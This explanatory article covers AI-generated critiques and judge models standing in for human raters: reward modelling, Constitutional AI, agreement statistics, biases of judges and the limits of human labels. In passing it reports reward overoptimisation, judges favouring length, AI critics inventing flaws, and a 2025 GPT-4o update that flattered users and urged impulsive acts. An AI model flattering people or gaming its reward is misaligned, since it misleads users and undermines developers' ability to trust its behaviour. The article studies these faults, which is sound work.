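# AI-Generated Critiques as a Proxy for Human Judgement: How Reliable They Are and How They Drift from Real Preferences

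## What is an AI-generated critique, and what does it stand in for?

An AI-generated critique is a language model's written comment on the faults and merits of a piece of work, usually another model's answer, with or without a score. Companies that build AI systems use these critiques to find errors, compare systems and decide which behaviour training should strengthen. People used to do most of this work. The critique is therefore a proxy, which developers measure or optimise in place of human judgement. It is useful only to the extent that people would have judged in much the same way.

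The model often writes in a role set by a persona, a description of a real or invented person that can be one line or a whole life history. A judge model is a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two, sometimes after reading critiques and sometimes after writing its own. When it picks one, the result is a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with the preferred one marked. A reward model learns from many preference pairs to score any single output. The policy is the model being trained, and the critiques, judge model and reward model are all used to evaluate its outputs.

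Pairs become scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, and a lead of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer odds of 70 to 30. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, that only the difference between scores matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but its score for a single answer means nothing on its own.

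### From a draft answer to a trained model

In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back while he is on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The chatbot writes two drafts. Draft A says in three sentences that an occasional dose is unlikely to hurt most people, that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys, and that paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Draft B takes a page to explain how the drugs interact, list the warning signs of kidney trouble and the other medicines that add to the risk, and advise him to see a doctor before taking any painkiller.

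The developer now prompts a model three times for a critique, each time with a different persona. As a retired bus driver with high blood pressure, the model writes that A is clear and that he got lost in B's second paragraph. As a hospital pharmacist, it criticizes A for not mentioning water tablets, which make the kidney risk much worse. As a woman who looks after a father with failing kidneys, it writes that only B would have stopped her from giving him the ibuprofen.

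A judge model receives the question, both drafts and the three critiques, and is asked to name the better draft. Its preference can also be expressed as a probability. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, numbered the candidates "1" and "2", measured the probability that the model would write each digit next, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. They showed the model every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour a candidate for its position alone. In some versions, the model first wrote out its reasons, in effect a critique of its own, and the researchers fed that text back in before measuring the probabilities.

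Suppose the painkiller drafts come out at 0.7 for B. The developer stores the pair with B marked as preferred and trains a reward model on it with many thousands of others. Then the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. If most of the pairs favour the same kind of answer as this one, the chatbot will give longer and more cautious answers to everybody who asks about painkillers.

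A model stood in for the bus driver, the pharmacist and the daughter, a second model stood in for whoever would have weighed their opinions, and a third stood in for the second. Any one of these substitutions can be inaccurate even if the others are accurate. For example, a real bus driver with high blood pressure might have wanted the long answer.

Researchers often use personas to write prompts rather than to judge replies. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used them only to write the user's opening message, and a separate judge model chose between two replies. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which one model wrote the prompts in persona and later judged its own answers. Only 0.7% of the persona-written prompts were repeats, against 45.7% of randomly generated prompts. This is good evidence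 that personas make prompts more varied, but it doesn't show whether a model in the role of a pharmacist judges as a pharmacist would.

### Three uses of a critique

One use of AI-generated critiques is to help people evaluate text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game (the king is Steve, from Minecraft). Labellers who had the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who didn't. When people had deliberately written misleading answers, labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. A critique used this way doesn't need to match anyone's opinion, because the labeller can check it against the story and reject it if it's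 bad. But the labeller can't check a flaw the model doesn't mention, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them.

When developers use a judge model to evaluate a finished system, nobody checks the model's verdicts one by one. The developers run the system on a fixed set of prompts, have the judge model compare each answer with a reference or a rival's answer, and report the win rate, the share of comparisons the system wins. Liu and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard, but it is expensive and hard to scale, and many benchmarks now rely partly or wholly on judge models. A poor judge model produces a wrong ranking, which can do harm if somebody uses it to choose a medical chatbot, even though the ranking doesn't change the chatbot itself.

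When a judge model's verdicts are used to train a chatbot, the chatbot moves towards whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, and may start giving kinds of answer that nobody had seen when they tested the judge. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the pairs it learned from and still be badly wrong about the answers that optimisation favours. The danger is overoptimisation, where further training raises the proxy's score while people find the answers worse. A judge model may well be unsuitable for training a chatbot even if it is good enough to rank ten of them.

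### Whose judgement?

Suppose a hundred real patients read the two drafts, and 60 prefer B while 40 prefer A. The output a faithful proxy should give depends on what it is meant to stand in for.

Suppose 60 of 100 patients prefer B to A, and the other 40 prefer A. If the target is one patient's view, the proxy has to match that patient's preference, whatever the majority prefers. If the target is the spread of views in the group, the proxy should report the 60 to 40 split, preferably with some account of who falls on which side. This can be tested with PRISM, which Liu and colleagues use as their running example. It holds feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 people across 75 countries, together with their demographic details. If the target is the majority view, a proxy that returned B every time would be perfect, but it would conceal that two in five patients disagree.

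The last target is the view people would hold after reflection. Some of the 40 might change sides once they understood how ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, and some of the 60 might admit a month later that they never finished reading B. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, comes near this target when it distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs. This target may matter most in medicine, but it is also the hardest to test because a rater's first click does not record it.

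Developers often do not say which target they mean, and end up with whichever one their usual method implies. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the hundred pooled votes gives B a lead of about 0.4. The lead would be the same if all hundred patients shared one view and were each slightly unsure of it, so the pooled score does not distinguish a divided public from a hesitant one. A policy trained to maximise that score will drift towards B, the majority's choice, for every patient. Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward signal can systematically favour majority groups in this way.

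Nathan Lambert raises a more basic doubt in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey. The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, but people's preferences change with experience and with how a screen displays the options. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences are anything more than a device for measurement. Even if they are wrong, a proxy has no single verdict to match if the patients' own answers depend on which draft they saw first.

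### Why developers replace people

AI-generated critiques stand in for human judgement mostly because human judgement is expensive. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same label from a leading model costs under a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human example, counting only the annotators' labour, against $0.0102 for a synthetic dialogue and $0.0194 for a synthetic summary.

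The researchers then trained three small open models on each kind of data at matched budgets. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and never overtook it on summaries. But a judge model produced the win rates behind these results, and two of the researchers checked that judge by labelling just 50 comparisons per task. The experiment is strong evidence about price but weaker evidence that people would like the cheaper models better.

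Judge models are cheap enough to use at large scale. To label roughly 105,000 dialogues, Banerjee and colleagues had their judge model vote 32 times on each, producing more than three million verdicts for half of one university study. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave speed as one of their motives in *Constitutional AI*, because changing the objective means collecting a new set of human labels, whereas a developer using a judge model can rewrite its instructions.

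The drawbacks for the developer are harder to quantify. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not a bias they all share, so a developer who buys a hundred times as many gets a more precise estimate with the same bias.

### From Constitutional AI to current practice

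Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 and, according to Lambert, has continued to use the method to train its Claude models, with an updated constitution. In the original version, the researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its own answer against a written principle and rewrote it. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique is that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. After several rounds of critique and revision, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers.

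In a second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose between them according to one of the principles. Those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model, which then trained the policy. So about ten principles replaced human labels, but only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues admit they chose these principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

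They wanted the proxy to differ from their own raters because, in earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the assistant had learned to give them. The new method was meant to produce refusals with an explanation. Crowdworkers did prefer the resulting model, but they had been told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Strictly, a judge model that applies a written principle measures how well an answer follows that principle, not any of the four targets above. Whoever writes the principle is responsible for how well it matches those targets.

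Bai and colleagues named the technique reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared it directly with human feedback and had people judge the results, which is stronger evidence than a win rate from a judge model. On summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the untreated baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The policy trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with a judge model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well. These experiments used only Reddit posts and short conversations,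 and the models are several generations old.

AI feedback has since become a default method in this kind of training, according to Lambert, and it has taken new forms. One is the rubric, a critique divided in advance into separate criteria for a single prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric checks that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. It also checks that the answer conveys intrigue, which is harder to verify. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion, and the scores become the reward. The coding company Cursor used another form for its model Composer 2.5. A model reviews the policy's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the policy learns from the corrected version. NVIDIA combines feedback from models with human preference data from the contractor Scale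 AI.

Anthropic's documents show the same mixture. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution, which had become a long essay by 2026, "plays a crucial role in our training process". In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and says that later training aims to bring behaviour into line with the constitution. It also says that it still uses crowd workers for safety evaluation, adversarial testing and "preference selection", which means choosing the better of two answers. Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard this kind of human data as a major technical advantage.

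## How is a judge model checked against people?

A developer checks a judge model by having people and the model judge the same items, then comparing their verdicts. Suppose the developer of the painkiller chatbot wants to know whether to trust its judge model on health questions. It draws a few hundred real user questions at random, because almost any judge looks good on hand-picked pairs where one answer is obviously bad. The chatbot writes two answers to each question. At least three people label every pair without seeing one another's choices, and the judge model labels the same pairs under the same instructions.

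The developer then compares the model's agreement with the people to the people's agreement with one another, which is called the human ceiling. If two patients pick the same answer 70% of the time, a judge that agrees with each of them 68% of the time does about as well as another patient would, even though 68% looks low.

Most of the work in checking a judge model against people is collecting the human labels. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators score each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. Before labelling began, the annotators completed a trial round of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy. The researchers then ran 54 judge models on the same task.

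### Agreement, chance and correlation

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Papers on judge models still cite MT-Bench, a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges in that study agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance.

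Take 100 comparisons in which one judge model and one person each choose between answers A and B:

| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge prefers B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100. But the judge chose A 75% of the time and the person chose it 70% of the time, so they would often have agreed even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. They would both have chosen A in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and both have chosen B in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

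κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A judge that chose A every time would agree with this person 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero. A common scale from 1977 labels a kappa of 0.375 "fair", values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions, and kappa also depends on how evenly the verdicts are split. If the judge and the person had each chosen A half the time, the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5. Comparing kappas from different datasets is therefore risky.

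When judges score answers instead of choosing between two, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores and people's scores follow a straight-line relationship. Spearman's version does the same with ranks. Neither is affected by a constant difference in scores, so a judge that marks every answer 20 points too low can still have a perfect correlation. In *Judge's Verdict*, 36 of the 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

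For that test, Han and colleagues calculated each judge's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. They called 23 judges "human-like" because their averages were within one standard deviation of the human average. Another four were above that range, so they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers called these four "super-consistent", which is misleading because the label has nothing to do with whether a judge repeats its own scores.

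A judge model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator recognises the better answer 85% of the time and errs at random otherwise. Two annotators will then agree on 74.5% of pairs, but a judge that is always right will agree with each of them on 85%. A judge can also exceed human agreement, as Han and colleagues point out, by ignoring subtleties over which people reasonably differ. In this case the excess was tiny, since the best of the four judges had a kappa of 0.813. The pass mark is also uncertain, because it depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three pairs of annotators. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than choosing between two open-ended answers, so the result probably overstates how well judge models can stand in for human preferences.

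*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge, and why one overall figure may not be enough. The benchmark tests whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage dependence, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the replies. In a first check, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge's kappa with them was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between the people. On those figures, the judge is nearly as good as another human annotator.

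A second check used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and found a wider gap, with a kappa of 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.73 between people. On some rules, including the one against chatbots inventing a personal life, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But it agreed with people only 70% of the time on whether a reply was flattering, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Twenty replies per rule is a small sample, but a gap that large would matter to anyone using this judge to train a chatbot not to flatter.

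### Could the judge replace an annotator?

A developer with these figures still has to decide whether 0.71 is close enough to 0.76. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for making that decision. The test compares the judge with each human annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators as the standard. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

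Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled 100 pairs of answers. To compare the judge with Ana, the developer counts how many of the other two agree with each of them on every pair. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and both get one if they tie. If the judge does better on 12 pairs, Ana does better on 20, and they tie on 68, the judge gets 80 points and Ana gets 88.

Ana leads the judge by 0.08 points per pair, but she also costs far more, so the test gives the judge an allowance. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. The judge beats Ana if her lead is significantly smaller than the allowance. A t-test gives about −2.1 with an allowance of 0.2, which is significant, and about −0.4 with an allowance of 0.1, which isn't. The developer repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe and corrects for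 having run three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means at least two of the three.

The outcome therefore depends partly on a decision about money, so the same judge with the same labels beats Ana if she is an expert but not if she is a crowdworker. The test also favours predicting the majority view over reproducing the spread of opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on a task with fixed categories, a judge that always returns the annotators' majority vote gets the highest possible score. A judge that faithfully reproduced a 60 to 40 split among patients would score lower.

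The researchers tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting. Results varied even within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. No model passed on the tenth dataset, which came from MT-Bench, and without special prompting none of the six beat any of the three experts. The sample had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so the failure may be due as much to the small amount of data as to bad judging. Still, a developer could not have used this result to justify replacing those experts.

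Most preference data would not meet the test's requirements, because thousands of people contribute a few labels each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for this case. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56 by a statistically safe margin.

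Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. Some models couldn't handle some kinds of data, which left 201 pairings of model and dataset. The judge passed in 71 of them, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the one about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough. The researchers also checked the test itself on photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

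The test becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below that threshold, with values between 0.01 and 0.12 for images, video and speech. MultiPref, a text dataset, reached 0.28. A model can also pass overall but fail within a demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

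### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A judge can be wrong about a quarter of individual comparisons and still rank two systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system X to a reference system on 60% of prompts and prefer system Y to it on 50%. If the judge reverses the human verdict on a random quarter of prompts, X's measured win rate will be 55%, made up of three quarters of the 60% it won and a quarter of the 40% it lost. Y's will stay at 50%. X's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5, which will still be clear after a few thousand prompts.

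This only works if the judge's errors are unrelated to which system wrote the answer. If Y writes longer answers and the judge's bias toward length adds six points to Y's score, Y comes out ahead. Running more prompts then makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro re-score every reply that Claude had judged. Any two of the three judges agreed on only 74% to 86% of individual verdicts, but their rankings of the chatbots were almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This was a favourable case, because the chatbots' rates of rule-breaking ranged from about 14% to 68%, which made them easy to rank. The rates also depended on the judge, and GPT-5.4 gave rates up to 13 percentage points higher than Claude did. Even where the three judges agreed, they could all have differed from people in the same way.

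*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judge models directly with human votes and got a worse result. In its preregistered experiment, five judges decided 4,000 contests among nine systems, and their median kappa with the human votes was 0.217. Their rankings missed the threshold set in advance, even without the judge that agreed least with people. For the other four, the median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.778, equivalent to putting about four of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Two cheap models, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than two larger Claude models did. So the common claim that judge models rank systems reliably seems safe when the systems are far apart in quality, but much less so when they are close.

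Training depends on a judge model's individual verdicts, but the usual validation methods reveal little about them. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a judge may match people in aggregate but have difficulty with different items.

### Repetition, order and length

Some checks need no human labels, and the easiest is to run the judge again and see whether it gives the same score. This is useful for detecting noise, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that it is a poor measure of agreement with people. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but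 further from the human scores, overrating the answers by 23 points on average.

Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the gap, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. However, both judges were small, old models, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than current chatbots. Tiwari's experiment shows that a judge can be consistent and wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this is true of current judges.

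A judge should also give the same verdict when the two answers swap places. The standard check is to run every pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position twice, which means it preferred a different answer each time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judges had to pick a winner, this happened in 24% of pairs for the best of four judges and 53% for the worst. Newer and larger models can be inconsistent too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts.

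Other researchers report only the net preference for one position, which can look much better. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 20 pairs and whichever comes second on another 20, its net bias is zero, although it has contradicted itself on 40 pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and found net biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Leading models generally did better than small ones, but a low net bias does not rule out frequent reversals.

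Position bias can favour either the first or the second answer. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favoured the first on every criterion, while the three in *BayesJudge* (2026) leaned towards the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second both times.

The usual remedy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, is to accept a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers are swapped, and to record a tie otherwise. This removes the net bias, but a judge that contradicts itself on half the pairs gives no preference for half the data. The lost pairs tend to be the close ones, because order matters most when the answers are similar in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

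Length bias is harder to test for because people sometimes prefer longer answers for good reasons. The patients who preferred the page-long draft about ibuprofen may have wanted the warning signs of kidney trouble. The audit of 21 judges used the correlation between length and the judge's verdicts, which doesn't separate a reasonable preference from a bias. *PRIMEAPE* instead measures how much more often a judge favours the longer answer than human annotators do. GPT-4o mini favoured length by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured it by 1.9 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. That is good evidence of bias, because the annotators had rated the two answers equal.

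Researchers can also remove the effect of length statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge model prefers their answers, has a version that does this, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) still describes length bias as a persistent problem. The correction can go too far if it also removes the part of the preference for length that people share. Sometimes the judges are wrong for reasons other than length. When Tiwari controlled for length, Llama's correlation with the human raters changed only from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364.

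### Experts and other panels

Early studies of judge models mostly covered general chat, which people can judge without special training. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, studied two fields that require it. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared two answers to each of 25 questions in their own field, and GPT-4 compared the same answers. The model agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

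Telling the model to judge as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in both fields. Each field had 25 questions, so the gain was one question per field, which is no evidence that the instruction helped.

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed this kind of harm and focused on how closely an answer followed the instructions. The model also tended to treat detail as clarity, while the experts worried that too much information would overwhelm a client. The judge Szymanski and colleagues used is now several generations old, and newer models may well catch more of these errors.

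Recent evidence is limited. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, compared GPT-5.4 mini with human graders on 15 model-written solutions. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the graders' average, its kappa on whether a solution passed was 0.40, and it failed the alternative annotator test. The sample is too small to show that it is a bad judge, but the results don't justify replacing the graders with it. Using other judge models changed how strict the scores were but not how the systems ranked, much as in *EUDAIMONIA*.

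A judge model can agree better with experts than with ordinary people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Random noise among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the difference, because their combined ratings were reliable. A panel of three experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times as large did not close the gap. A developer who reported only that the judge "correlates with human ratings" would leave it unclear which group was meant.

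## How sound is the human judgement it is checked against?

All of these tests count a disagreement between the judge model and people as the judge's mistake. Often the judge is wrong, but the rater may have clicked carelessly, missed a false statement or enjoyed being flattered, and sometimes two careful raters want different things. In any of these cases, a good judge model can be marked wrong for a sound judgement.

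### Noise and real disagreement

Patients may split 60 to 40 over the ibuprofen drafts because they firmly disagree or because each of them is undecided. The developer can find out which by asking the same patients again next week, before their standards have had time to shift. Patients with firm views will all repeat their choice. If every patient is undecided, with a 60% chance of picking B each time, only about 52% will repeat theirs (0.6² + 0.4²).

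The undecided patients' votes are mostly noise, and using the majority vote as the label reduces that noise. When Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%. But if 40 patients firmly want A and are outvoted, the majority label discards their preference.

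In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators disagree in two sets of preference pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers ignored pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and still found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users saw more agreement than there really was.

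The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. A person could reasonably prefer either. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers judged these causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that a dissenting label is a mistake.

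A reward model trained on majority or average labels doesn't learn that people disagreed. On HelpSteer2, one such model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and still by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual label did not fix this, but having the model predict a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, helped. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault in judge models, which picked a winner even when people were split. The judges also marked down answers that refused an unsafe request or asked the user to clarify a vague one, though a developer may want that behaviour.

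### When one rater would accept two answers

A single rater may also consider more than one rating correct for the same item, usually because the instructions are vague or some context is missing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". Suppose ten people have to mark the comment "typical of you people" as toxic or not toxic. Three are sure it is toxic, three are sure it isn't, and four think it depends on who is talking to whom. The form doesn't offer that option, so those four choose "not toxic". The developer records seven votes to three against toxicity, although seven of the ten would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable rating.

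Now two judge models rate the same comment. Judge M identifies both readings and picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge N misses the hostile reading and picks "not toxic". Judge N matches the majority label, so it looks like the better judge. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be much better off with Judge M.

Guerdan and colleagues propose that human and model raters tick every rating they consider reasonable, forming what they call a response set. They prove that nobody can recover response sets from forced choices alone, because infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion would produce the same votes. The exception is a form that includes an option such as "maybe" and clearly explains when to use it.

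The choice of method can change which judge ranks best. On a dataset of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by forced-choice labels, while Mistral Small, the best judge by response sets, ranked second from bottom. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard method could select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. However, they had no response sets from people for these tasks, so they reconstructed them from forced choices, under a range of assumptions about how many people who voted "no" would also have accepted "yes". How often the standard method selects a worse judge in practice is therefore still unknown.

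In the same experiments, rating 100 items in both formats was enough to correct the remaining forced-choice labels almost as well as complete data would have. A developer who has only old forced-choice labels can at least compare the judge with the full spread of votes instead of only the majority choice.

### Faults that raters miss

Some questions have a right answer, and raters get it wrong because they overlook something. In the summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those who had a model's critiques still found it only 45% of the time. In model-written summaries, labellers found something wrong in 54% of cases on their own and 78% with critiques, which also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A developer checking a judge model against these labellers would therefore have a noticeably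 stricter human standard if the labellers had critiques to help them.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of computer code. The researchers compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, though some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved.

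The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another person read the critique and checked the answer, and in 24% of cases that person lowered the rating substantially. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers, and its critiques may have led some reviewers to find fault. About three quarters of the critiques also did not turn up a problem serious enough to lower the rating that much.

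CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than the contractors did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Some invented bugs are unavoidable, since a critique with more complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Newer models also invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, describes confident, specific criticisms of figures that the reviewing model had never received.

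Even a valid critique can mislead human raters by directing their attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique covers much of the evidence but influences which issues human supervisors examine. For example, a rater who reads four fair complaints about the style of a medical answer may never check the dose it recommends.

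### Answers that please

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI pressed ahead because of the users' response, began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

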